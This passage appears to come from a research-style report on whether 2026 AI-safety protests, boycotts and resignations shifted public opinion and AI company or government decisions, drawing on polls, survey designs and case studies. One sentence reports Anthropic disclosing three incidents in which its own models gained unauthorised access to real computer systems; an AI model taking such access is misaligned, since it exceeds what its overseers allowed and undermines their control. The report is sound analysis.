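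Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also shows opinion of AI getting worse while more people use it. In March 2026, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025, as The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports. Pew found a rise of only two points between June 2025 and June 2026. One reason may be that Pew offers a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 37% chose. Someone who went from slightly hopeful to slightly worried could choose that answer both times, but would have to switch sides in the Quinnipiac poll.

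### Why more protest and more worry may go together

Even if concern had risen steadily with the number of protesters, this wouldn't show that the protests caused the increase. Worried people are more likely to join protests, so concern can increase turnout. A frightening incident, for example, can increase both.

An alternative explanation is that more people now use AI and see its faults for themselves. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who never used AI for personal activities fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 24% used chatbots daily in February 2026. But personal experience doesn't always lead to worry. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) in February and March, 34% of heavy users had a negative view of AI, compared with 46% of people who didn't use it. This doesn't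 prove that using AI reassures people, because those who dislike it may avoid it.

In Pew's surveys, the share of all adults who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. QuitGPT or Irreplaceable may have reinforced this fear of job losses, but they were hardly its only source. A worker may have got it from an employer's announcement, a news article or a friend who was laid off.

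Data centres have given people a more local reason to object. In the ABC poll, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new ones, and even more opposed building them in their own communities. In a poll reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% said their biggest concern was higher electricity costs, and 21% said job losses. Protests may have contributed, since people demonstrated against data centres across the United States in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. But most of the demonstrators were neighbours and ratepayers objecting to construction, so any influence they had can't be credited to marches about extinction.

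Lawsuits also produce news without protests. In the wrongful-death case over Adam Raine, reporters could draw on court documents and write about his family's grief. The AI Safety Newsletter (2026) reported in late November that companies were also facing lawsuits over loss of control. Those reports came too late to affect the September and October polls, but they will make it harder to isolate the effect of the November protests.

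Several of these causes coincided in July 2026. The San Francisco march took place on the 11th, and news of the break-in at Hugging Face followed on the 16th. The data centre protests and an open letter calling for control over the pace of AI development also came that month. A monthly poll would show only their combined effect.

The ABC poll ended on 13 October, a week before the "Freeze AI Now" walkout and more than a month before the protest when Anthropic's shares began trading, so neither protest can have contributed to its figure of 57%. The poll was also American, while many of the best-documented marches and fake advertisements were in London. American news outlets may have covered them, but a British poll would be a better place to look for their effect.

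### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The largest burst of attention to extinction risk in 2026 followed a resignation, not a protest. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced in seven posts on X that he had left Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Hubinger also put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

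Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen the posts within two days. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reported 169 million views by 13 September. Even allowing for repeat views, this was a large audience for an argument about extinction. The comedians' videos of their subway posters had about 7.5 million views by August.

Coverage of Coxon and Hubinger also reached well beyond the technology press. SmarterArticles mentions CBS, the BBC and the Guardian, and The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* describes shock waves far beyond the AI industry. The February march in London got a lot of press coverage for a protest of 300 people, but much less than Coxon and Hubinger did. A list of outlets allows only a rough comparison. For a more precise one, researchers would need to search the same newspapers for the same terms and count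 the articles published in the week of the resignation and in the weeks of the largest protests. They would also have to separate coverage of the February march from coverage of that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and coverage of the November protest from coverage of Anthropic's stock market debut.

The effect of the resignation is easier to isolate than that of a march because people were viewing Coxon's own posts, although other events could explain why the posts spread so far. Coxon's thread had 28 times as many views as the post in which Jan Leike, a leading safety researcher, announced his own resignation from OpenAI. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, argues that concern had been building before Coxon resigned, so what looked like another researcher quitting over safety caught "like wildfire". Hubinger's reply must also have helped, since senior employees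 rarely agree in public with someone who has just denounced their company.

If that explanation is right, activists may have helped by making people more receptive to the warning. The protests may also have influenced employees, as Reichstadter had stood outside Anthropic a year earlier, appealing for ten people of integrity. But without evidence that Coxon or his readers had noticed the protests, both possibilities remain guesses. There is better evidence that Coxon influenced the protests, since he later joined the one outside Anthropic in November and brought it some publicity.

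Despite such a large audience, opinion about the speed of AI did not noticeably change. About two weeks after the resignation, 64% of respondents in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 65% in the YouGov poll from the end of May. Differences between the two pollsters could hide a modest rise. The poll in which AI ranked last of 13 issues also dates from September. Gold's article appeared on the 16th, so some voters may have answered before Coxon resigned, and the ranking can't show how much his warning changed their priorities.

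### Searches and news counts

A search is better evidence of interest than a view, because a person has to decide to look something up, but it doesn't show whether they are worried, curious or writing an essay. A 2025 study by Trippenbach and colleagues, which ranked messages about AI risk, also charted search interest in the subject and found little lasting rise after expert warnings. The study came out before Coxon resigned, so it can't show whether the interest he aroused lasted longer. It is still a reason to check searches again a month or two after a surge before concluding that the public has started paying attention.

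Google Trends, the usual source of search data, shows how popular a search is relative to the highest point on the chart. This is useful for comparing two campaigns. During the April 2022 protests, searches for Just Stop Oil in Britain peaked at 3% of Extinction Rebellion's highest level. But if the week of Coxon's resignation sets the top of the chart at 100, interest in a march could double from 1 to 2 and still be almost invisible. To find the effect of a march, a researcher should also make a chart that leaves out September.

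News counts have a similar problem, because other events in the same week affect them. Social Change Lab thought the Russian invasion of Ukraine had crowded out coverage of the April 2022 protests. For an AI protest, the other news is often about AI too, which can inflate the count instead.

The following example is invented. Suppose newspapers usually publish 400 articles a week about AI extinction risk. In the week of a large protest they publish 520, and the organisers announce a 30% increase in coverage. That same week, however, a company launches a popular product and all AI coverage rises by 20%. If articles about extinction had risen at the same rate, there would have been 480 without a protest:

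- Expected number of articles: 400 × 1.20 = 480
- Excess over the expected number: 520 − 480 = 40

The organisers' figure of 120 extra articles has fallen to 40. If the weekly count normally varies by about 50, an excess of 40 could be ordinary variation or a real effect of the protest, so the organisers have not shown whether the protest had an effect.

The result also depends on product news raising all AI coverage equally. If reporters wrote hundreds of reviews of the new product without mentioning extinction, the expected figure would be closer to 400, and more of the coverage could be attributed to the protest. A researcher could check how coverage of extinction changed after earlier launches.

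Data from more protests would also help. If the excess averaged 40 articles over ten separate protest weeks, the normal variation in that average would be about 50 divided by the square root of 10, or 16 articles. That excess would be hard to attribute to chance, though it could still reflect the organisers' choice of weeks.

News counts also give an article that only reports an arrest the same weight as one that explains recursive self-improvement. Researchers could separate the two kinds by classifying articles with an AI model, a method Mayrhofer and colleagues used on German climate coverage.

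News reports about AI risk tend to feature insiders prominently. When Ortutay and Sanders explained why loss of control had become a more pressing concern, they noted that even the leaders of companies developing frontier AI were calling for a slowdown. Protesters' contributions can be easier to overlook. Gold's article about the September poll carried a Reuters photograph of an anti-AI protester, although the news was about voters. A search for the names of protest groups would probably miss that article.

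### Surveys around Just Stop Oil's protests

The closest model for measuring an AI protest comes from the climate movement. Just Stop Oil planned to disrupt the M25 motorway around London for a week in November 2022. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance, so it had the polling company YouGov survey 1,741 people on 4 November, before the campaign started. Activists climbed onto gantries above the motorway from 7 to 11 November, and YouGov asked 1,415 of the same people the same questions from 14 to 21 November.

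The share who had heard of Just Stop Oil rose from 87% to 92%. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Social Change Lab equated this increase with 1.75 million people across Britain, based on a net gain of about 37 people in the survey. Asking the same people twice makes such a small change easier to detect, because it can't come from differences between two samples.

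The COP27 climate summit in Egypt, which ran from 6 to 18 November, could also have affected the results. Support for climate policies also rose between the surveys, and Social Change Lab attributed that mainly to the summit. To separate the effects of the protests from those of the summit, it looked at which people had changed their minds. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, but not of climate policies. Social Change Lab reasoned that news about the summit would have affected views on policy too, so the link with Friends of the Earth probably came from the protests.

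This argument is sensible, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. Someone who chose to read more about the environment that fortnight could have come across both groups without changing their views on policy. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) later presented the finding in *Nature Sustainability*. The study's design supports the cautious "linked to" in the title, but not "caused".

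The researchers also found signs of polarisation. People who knew more about Just Stop Oil tended to support climate policies less if they identified little with Friends of the Earth, and more if they identified strongly with it. This pattern was clear when the researchers compared how much people knew overall, but weaker and not statistically significant when they looked at how awareness had changed during the campaign. The clearer result could arise because committed supporters and opponents of climate policy both follow Just Stop Oil closely, so it is weak evidence that the protests caused the polarisation.

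The survey itself may have influenced the answers. Being asked about Just Stop Oil on 4 November could have made people pay more attention when the group appeared on the news the next week. Social Change Lab also asked about the radical and moderate groups together, which may have exaggerated the contrast between them, as in the radical flank experiments. Everyone answered within about ten days of the protests, too soon to show whether the gain lasted.

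For the April 2022 protests, Social Change Lab had instead surveyed a new sample of about 2,000 people each time, on 29 March, 9 April and 19 April. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* reports that 63% knew about the protests by the last survey. Concern about climate change did not change significantly. The share willing to take part in climate activism rose from 8.7% to 11.3%, but the underlying change was not statistically significant by the usual standard once the researchers allowed for the number of things they had tested. Using new samples avoids influencing people by asking them twice, but makes small changes harder to detect. A reader objected that a backlash might take longer than a few days to appear, and the researchers agreed that they would have missed a later one.

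Researchers could combine the two designs for an AI protest. Irreplaceable announced its October walkout in advance, so researchers would have had time to question people before it. Ideally, they would question some of the same people again after the protest, along with a new group to check whether the first interview had affected the answers. They would ask separately about extinction, jobs and data centres. If concern about all three rose equally after a protest about extinction, general AI news would be a more likely cause than the protest. Another round two months later could show whether any change lasted.

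The hardest part would be finding enough people who had noticed the protest. Just Stop Oil was already famous and disrupted one of the busiest roads in Britain for a week, yet only about 70 more people in the sample had heard of it afterwards. A march of 300 people through King's Cross might reach too few people for a national survey of 1,400 to detect any effect. Researchers could do better with a poster campaign that appeared on only one Tube line, by surveying passengers on that line and on others. They would have to work quickly, because photographs of the posters would soon reach both groups online.

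## How companies and governments have responded

The response of a company or government to a protest is often on the public record, whereas surveys may miss a small march's effect on public opinion. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) examined 43 cases in which people made demands of those who build, use or govern AI systems. The cases range from a complaint about an airline's chatbot to the first hunger strike outside Anthropic.

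The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, for words like "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit". They added cases from the news and two academic studies, which gave them 87 candidates. They kept only cases in which identifiable people had made a specific demand of an identifiable organisation, which excluded manifestos and general complaints online. They stopped adding cases when they were learning nothing new from them, which qualitative researchers call saturation. One researcher classified every case, and two others each checked half.

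### Six ways to resist a demand

Most organisations resisted at first. Pi and colleagues sorted their responses into six kinds:

- **Denying responsibility.** Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a fare, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.
- **Denying or playing down the harm.** An executive of an American eating disorders charity accused a user of making up complaints about its chatbot, which had been giving people weight-loss tips.
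- **Restricting who can complain, or where.** The facial recognition company Clearview AI argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to it because it was based in New York.
- **Defending the system.** Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, called the algorithm that graded school-leavers in 2020 "robust".
- **Withholding information.** Houston's school district treated the formula behind its teachers' performance scores as proprietary.
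- **Conceding a little, or late.** Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace the tool it used to set Medicaid budgets, and still hadn't finished in 2026.

Anthropic used none of these six kinds of resistance when Reichstadter fasted outside its offices for 30 days in 2025. Pi and colleagues coded its response as "symbolic or no response" and the outcome as "symbolic or no outcome". They gave the same two codes to the March 2023 open letter that asked developers to pause for six months. All six kinds of resistance are ways of answering a complaint, and a company that can safely ignore a demand doesn't need them.

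Pi and colleagues classified 30 of the 43 cases as having produced at least one substantive result, such as compensation, a new policy or the withdrawal of a system. Seven were still undecided, and six had produced a symbolic result or none. The 70% success rate can't be generalized to all challenges to AI systems, because the researchers chose cases for their variety and could only find those that had become public. Nobody knows how many other petitions and letters went unanswered and unreported. One of the sources was also research on decisions to discontinue algorithms, which would tend to add successes to the sample.

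Some of the successes were also fragile. San Francisco banned city agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, but voters weakened the city's oversight of police surveillance in 2024.

### What made success more likely

Pi and colleagues identified five factors that helped campaigns succeed: people could trace a concrete harm to a particular organisation, they formed a visible coalition, the organisation had an affordable alternative, a court or regulator could enforce a decision, and campaigners framed the problem well. As an example of good framing, some people who couldn't get access to an algorithm won by arguing that the authorities had denied them a fair chance to challenge its results.

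Even a large coalition achieved little if the organisation it was pressuring had no acceptable alternative or nobody could enforce the rules. The quickest successes had several advantages. In December 2020, Stanford's hospital took only days to drop an algorithm that had left front-line doctors out of the first round of Covid vaccinations. The harm was immediate, everyone knew who was responsible, and staff could allocate the vaccines themselves.

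The 2023 pause letter had famous signatories and worldwide publicity, but it warned of a future harm and its demand threatened the industry's main business. Campaigns about existential risk usually have both problems, while campaigns about present harms can avoid the first. For example, the chatbot company Character.AI stopped allowing open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025, after bereaved families sued it and the press and regulators took an interest.

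These factors are a reasonable explanation of the 43 cases, but the researchers already knew how most of the cases had ended when they identified the factors. Predicting the outcomes of new campaigns would be a stronger test. The boycott of ChatGPT in early 2026 would be a useful test case because it began after most of the cases they studied.

### The QuitGPT boycott, day by day

QuitGPT was several weeks old when OpenAI signed its contract with the Pentagon. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* traces its momentum to early February 2026, when the main complaints included a political donation by OpenAI's president. While Anthropic was still deciding how to answer the Pentagon, Nick, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that more than 1.2 million people had joined QuitGPT.

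The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow "any lawful use" of their models, and had threatened to drop Anthropic, label it a "supply chain risk" and use a defence law to force it to remove its safeguards. Anthropic answered on Thursday 26 February with *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), insisting on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. Amodei pointed out that the government could already buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He thought autonomous weapons might one day be necessary, but that current models were too unreliable for them.

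On Friday, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology, and hours later Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) listed the same two limits and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. The company planned to enforce them by running the models only on cloud servers and involving its own safety systems and staff. But the contract permitted use for "all lawful purposes", and its restriction on monitoring Americans covered only their "private information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explained that this could have allowed the Pentagon to use location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers.

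Users reacted immediately. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) cites estimates from the analytics company Sensor Tower that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT's app 295% more often on Saturday 28 February than on the day before. One-star reviews rose by 775%. From Saturday to Tuesday, uninstalls averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days. The organisers' figure of almost 600% is about twice Sensor Tower's one-day increase.

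These percentages sound dramatic partly because few people uninstall ChatGPT on a normal day. Lee didn't publish the number of uninstalls. The number of Americans using the app fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but was only 2% lower than a week earlier. Much of the fall was probably the usual weekend dip. On Monday, worldwide use rose by 3%.

Claude reached first place in Apple's American App Store on Saturday, up from 124th a month earlier. The Pentagon dispute wasn't the only reason for the climb. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* that Claude ranked 42nd before Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials and had stayed in the top ten since. Sensor Tower's data placed it more than 20 places below the top on 22 February, so the two accounts disagree about how much of the rise came in the last week. Claude's American downloads rose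 37% on Friday, which Lee linked to Anthropic's refusal. Some of the new users were therefore probably rewarding Anthropic for refusing rather than punishing OpenAI for its deal.

### What the campaign counted

QuitGPT soon claimed more than 1.5 million participants. Farrant reported that the total included people who had cancelled a subscription, shared a boycott message or signed up on the website. If Nick's figure was right, at least four-fifths of the participants had joined before OpenAI signed the contract. FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* gave a later total of 2.5 million, which also included people who had only pledged to stop using the app.

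Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) cites the operator of the campaign's Instagram account, who said it gained about 10,000 followers after the news of the contract. That is far fewer than 1.5 million, though people can leave ChatGPT without following a boycott on Instagram.

Even if all 2.5 million had stopped using ChatGPT, they would have been less than 0.3% of its more than 900 million weekly users. *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, by Alberto, estimates what a much larger boycott would cost OpenAI. If 10 million people left and 5% of them had been paying, OpenAI would lose 500,000 subscriptions, worth about $10 million a month. Over a year, that would be 0.4% of the roughly $30 billion in revenue the company was aiming for in 2026. The organisers estimate that they directly caused 200,000 cancellations, which would cost OpenAI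 about $4 million a month at the same price.

OpenAI could easily afford such losses, but it may have worried about a longer decline, or about what investors and potential employees would think when users were posting instructions for deleting its product.

### The amended contract and the protest

Altman approached the Pentagon about changing the contract, and by Monday 2 March they had agreed on new wording. It ruled out intentional surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from commercial sources. The Pentagon also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract. Axios reported that the two sides had not yet signed the new wording.

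QuitGPT protested outside OpenAI's headquarters on Tuesday 3 March, the day after OpenAI published the changes, so the turnout can't have caused them. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reported about three dozen people, and Open Magazine's *‘QuitGPT’* reported 40 to 50. The protest was announced in advance, but it would have been a minor worry for a company that was already losing users and facing criticism from its own staff.

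Platformer's reporter found that most of the protesters used AI regularly and that many had recently left ChatGPT. Their concerns included surveillance, billionaires, data centres and human extinction. One woman had switched to Gemini but hadn't followed the military dispute closely. The reporter doubted that people with so little in common formed a coalition.

The new wording met only part of QuitGPT's demands. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026), legal researcher Charlie Bullock considered it a significant improvement on surveillance but noted that it did nothing about autonomous weapons. OpenAI maintained that its cloud-only arrangement already made such weapons impossible. The new wording bans only "intentional" surveillance, and legal experts questioned whether anyone could enforce the ban. The change did not affect political donations, which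 were the campaign's original complaint.

### Why OpenAI changed its mind

The boycott was one of several pressures on OpenAI that weekend. Many OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at the company, wrote on X that he didn't think the deal "was worth it", and nearly 500,000 people viewed his post. Some staff wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and explain it to them. In a message he sent to employees before sharing it publicly, Altman admitted that the announcement had been rushed and had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

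Amodei believed that OpenAI's staff had influenced the original deal too, writing in a leaked memo that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms mainly because it "cared about placating employees". He was not a neutral witness, and he later apologised for the memo's tone and called it out of date. He also seems to have written it on the Friday, before most of the uninstalls, so it isn't evidence of why OpenAI changed the contract afterwards.

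Outside criticism best explains what OpenAI changed. A surge in uninstalls can show a company that people are angry, but not that they want a clause about commercially purchased data. Amodei had raised the problem of purchased data in his statement, and critics spent the weekend asking whether OpenAI's contract solved it. Altman himself tried to answer questions on X, where he had received thousands. He explained the new clause by saying that "there was so much focus on this", the closest he came to acknowledging public pressure, and didn't mention the boycott.

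Anthropic's refusal probably mattered more than any of the campaigners' tactics. It gave critics a standard to judge OpenAI by and gave users an alternative to ChatGPT. The historian Rutger Bregman, an early promoter of QuitGPT, argued that successful boycotts are narrow and easy, with a clear target and good alternatives. Switching chatbots takes a few minutes, and Anthropic had recently made it easier by letting people import what another chatbot remembered about them. If Anthropic had not just turned down a similar deal, OpenAI's contract might have attracted much less attention.

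The Pentagon also had to agree to the change, which was an easy concession because it denied wanting to do what the new clause prohibited. One official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute had never been about mass surveillance.

The boycott may have made OpenAI act faster, since Altman reopened the contract within three days. But the employees' dissent and the detailed criticism would have been strong reasons to amend it even without QuitGPT. Internal messages from that weekend could show whether executives were discussing the uninstalls, the staff or the lawyers' objections.

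### Usage in the following months

Claude kept most of its new users through the spring. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) estimated that Claude's share of daily users among seven leading chatbot apps rose from about 4% in February to 10% in March. Apptopia's next monthly brief put Claude's US share at 13.1% in April, up from 1.5% in January. By another measure, the surge may have been fading. According to Statcounter data in TechRadar (2026), Claude's share of the visits that chatbots send to other websites more than doubled in a month, then slipped from 2.91% in March to 2.66% in April.

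ChatGPT's American share fell from 45.3% in January to 38.1% in April. That looks like a victory for the boycott until one compares it with the year before. Alberto reports that ChatGPT had already fallen from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026:

- January 2025 to January 2026: 23.8 points in 12 months, or about 2.0 points a month
- January to April 2026: 7.2 points in 3 months, or 2.4 points a month

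ChatGPT therefore lost users' loyalty only slightly faster than before. If the earlier trend had continued, it would have lost about six points by April anyway, so the boycott, the Pentagon contract, the Super Bowl commercials and other new factors would together account for just over one point. This estimate is rough because the earlier decline might have slowed, in which case the boycott's effect would have been larger.

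ChatGPT's earlier losses in market share had ordinary commercial causes. Fortune (2026) reported in early February that Google's Gemini had grown from 14.7% to 25.2% of the market in a year, and Musk's Grok from 1.6% to 15.2%. ChatGPT's downloads still rose by 8% in March, so its share fell partly because other apps were growing faster.

People did not give up chatbots, and QuitGPT had never asked them to. The number of Americans using the apps each day fell 1.5% in April but was still 3.8% higher than in February.

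### The letter from British politicians

PauseAI UK's August 2025 letter to Hassabis, signed by 63 British politicians, was about a narrower issue, the government's early access to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving the AI Security Institute early access would take Google some time and might require it to give up some secrecy, but would not stop it from releasing the model.

The institute got early access to the next model, Gemini 3 Pro, but PauseAI UK has not reported that the company replied or said the letter had influenced it. The institute may also have asked for access itself.

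The letter's effect on the politicians is easier to trace. Several of the members of parliament who signed it later spoke in a December debate on AI safety that PauseAI UK had proposed and helped to organise. The group sent every member a memo beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. Such debates don't change the law, but this one meant that several politicians had already spoken publicly about AI safety when the group began lobbying for amendments to a cybersecurity bill.

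### Google and military contracts

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone video programme, is a clearer success. Employees learned of the contract from the press in March 2018. Pi and colleagues report that more than 4,000 signed a petition against it (Harrison's figure of 3,000 may be an earlier count), and several resigned. By June, Google had promised to let the contract expire in 2019, and it soon published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons.

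Employees had power that customers and street protesters don't have, because Google needed their skills and they could leave for a competitor. The company could also meet their demand just by letting a contract expire.

The same approach failed against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that Google and Amazon signed with the Israeli government in 2021. Hundreds of workers have written letters and held demonstrations against it. But the contract bars the companies from cutting off services because of a boycott, perhaps because the Israeli government had learned from what happened with Maven.

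The protest over Maven ended one project and led to a set of principles, but it didn't permanently keep Google out of military work. In March 2026, Platformer noted that Google had a contract with the Pentagon.

### Local campaigns against data centres

Campaigners against data centres often need to persuade only a town council. In early 2024, residents of the small town of Peculiar, Missouri, learned that the developer Diode Ventures was planning a $1.5 billion data centre there. Non-disclosure agreements had prevented their elected representatives from telling them the details. A woman from Chesterton, Indiana, who had helped defeat a similar project in her town, shared her campaign materials. In October 2024, Peculiar's board of aldermen removed data centres from the permitted uses in its zoning rules, which ended the project.

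The residents knew where the data centre would go and which aldermen would vote on it, and those aldermen lived in the same town. The town could also reject it without changing anything. Residents did not need to be against AI, since someone who used ChatGPT every day could still object to the noise, the land use or the secrecy.

*OpenAI wanted a feel-good influencer trip. It created a 'comms disaster' instead* (Sataua, 2026) reported in August 2026 that New York had just enacted a one-year moratorium on building certain AI data centres. This is one of the few times a government has halted part of the AI industry's expansion. The moratorium may have been a response to residents' protests, but higher electricity bills give politicians a reason to act even without protests.

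In the same article, Sataua noted that OpenAI was reportedly close to a $500 billion data centre deal in Ohio. A moratorium in New York therefore gives local residents what they want, but developers build elsewhere, so it would slow frontier AI only if many states adopted similar rules.

Companies have also made voluntary concessions. In early March 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed a pledge at the White House to pay for the new electricity generation that their data centres need. Platformer pointed out that the pledge has no penalties and relies on states and local utilities to enforce it. The pledge resembles the sixth kind of response that Pi and colleagues describe, a concession that reduces the pressure but may not fix the problem.

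By March 2026, pro-AI political committees had raised almost $200 million to oppose regulation, more than double the amount raised by groups in favour of it, according to Platformer. Meta alone planned to spend $65 million on that year's elections. Platformer linked this spending to worsening public opinion of AI. Campaigners who make people worry about AI may therefore also lead the industry to spend more to stop politicians from acting on that worry.

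### The calls for a slower pace

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI development to slow down. Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported him, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Protesters had spent a year asking these company heads for something similar.

Amodei then proposed a more modest law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and it would let the government block dangerous training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. The protesters outside Anthropic that month wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, which his plan would allow with interruptions.

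The waiting period shows that the proposal is meant to address AI systems speeding up the development of their successors. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI attributed its own slower releases to its safety requirements. In September it shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief told reporters this was because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

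That summer's safety findings would have given the companies reason for concern even without protests. Two weeks after news of the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Executives would have known far more about these incidents than the protesters did.

Employees had also spoken up before their bosses. On 28 July more than 1,100 people working at AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei's title echoes theirs. Coxon's resignation in September made the disagreement within Anthropic hard to ignore. Staff may well have been more persuasive than outsiders, as they were over Maven and the Pentagon contract.

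Commercial interest is a less flattering explanation. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. The leading developers can afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than small competitors. A universal slowdown would also protect whoever is ahead, and Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public. However, the waiting period would most affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. The two motives can also coexist, because an executive who sincerely fears a race still prefers rules that don't let competitors overtake.

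No AI company is known to have cited protest as a reason for supporting a slower pace. This is only weak evidence that protest had no effect, because a company that credits a blockade or a hunger strike with changing its policy invites more of them. Even in March, when OpenAI was under obvious pressure, Altman blamed his own haste and didn't credit the boycott.

Protesters may have influenced the companies indirectly, through their employees. At the QuitGPT protest, people chanted "Quit your job!" and chalked the words on the street, while people entering and leaving the building avoided eye contact. Some of the 1,100 who signed the July letter must have walked past scenes like this. Researchers could ask the signers whether the protests affected their decision, and compare employees at the targeted offices with colleagues at other sites. Until someone does, the incidents and the employees'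 letter are better explanations for the executives' change of position, because both came from inside the companies shortly before the change.

### What the successful demands had in common

Most of the demands that companies and governments met were for a change to one specific decision. The people deciding also had an acceptable alternative, and refusing would have had a downside for them. The table compares five cases. The downsides are judged from events, since none of the organisations has published its reasoning.

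| Demand | Decision | Acceptable alternative | Cost of refusing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep OpenAI's models out of domestic surveillance, 2026 | Wording of one contract | Clauses that the Pentagon would accept | Angry staff, users leaving for Claude | Largely met on paper |
| Take Google out of Project Maven, 2018 | Renewal of one contract | Letting it expire | Staff resignations | Met |
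| Keep a data centre out of Peculiar, 2024 | One council vote | Leaving the land as it was | Angry voters | Met |
| Take Google out of Project Nimbus, since 2021 | Withdrawal from one contract | None without breaking the contract | Staff protests | Not met |
| Stop Anthropic from developing more powerful AI, 2025 | The company's whole business | None | A few days of bad press | Not met |

Project Nimbus shows that a specific demand isn't enough. Google's employees were as clear about what they wanted as they had been over Maven, but this time the company had more to lose by leaving the contract than by keeping it. The letter about Gemini is a less clear case. It concerned a specific decision with an easy alternative, but ignoring 63 politicians would probably have done Google little harm, which is one reason to doubt that the letter alone changed its behaviour.

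Campaigners for a pause could try to break their demand into decisions of this kind. The waiting period Amodei has proposed is one example, because a company can delay using a model without abandoning it, and anyone can check whether a law requires the delay. A company that waited alone would risk falling behind, so a government would have to penalize refusal and apply the same rule to the company's competitors.
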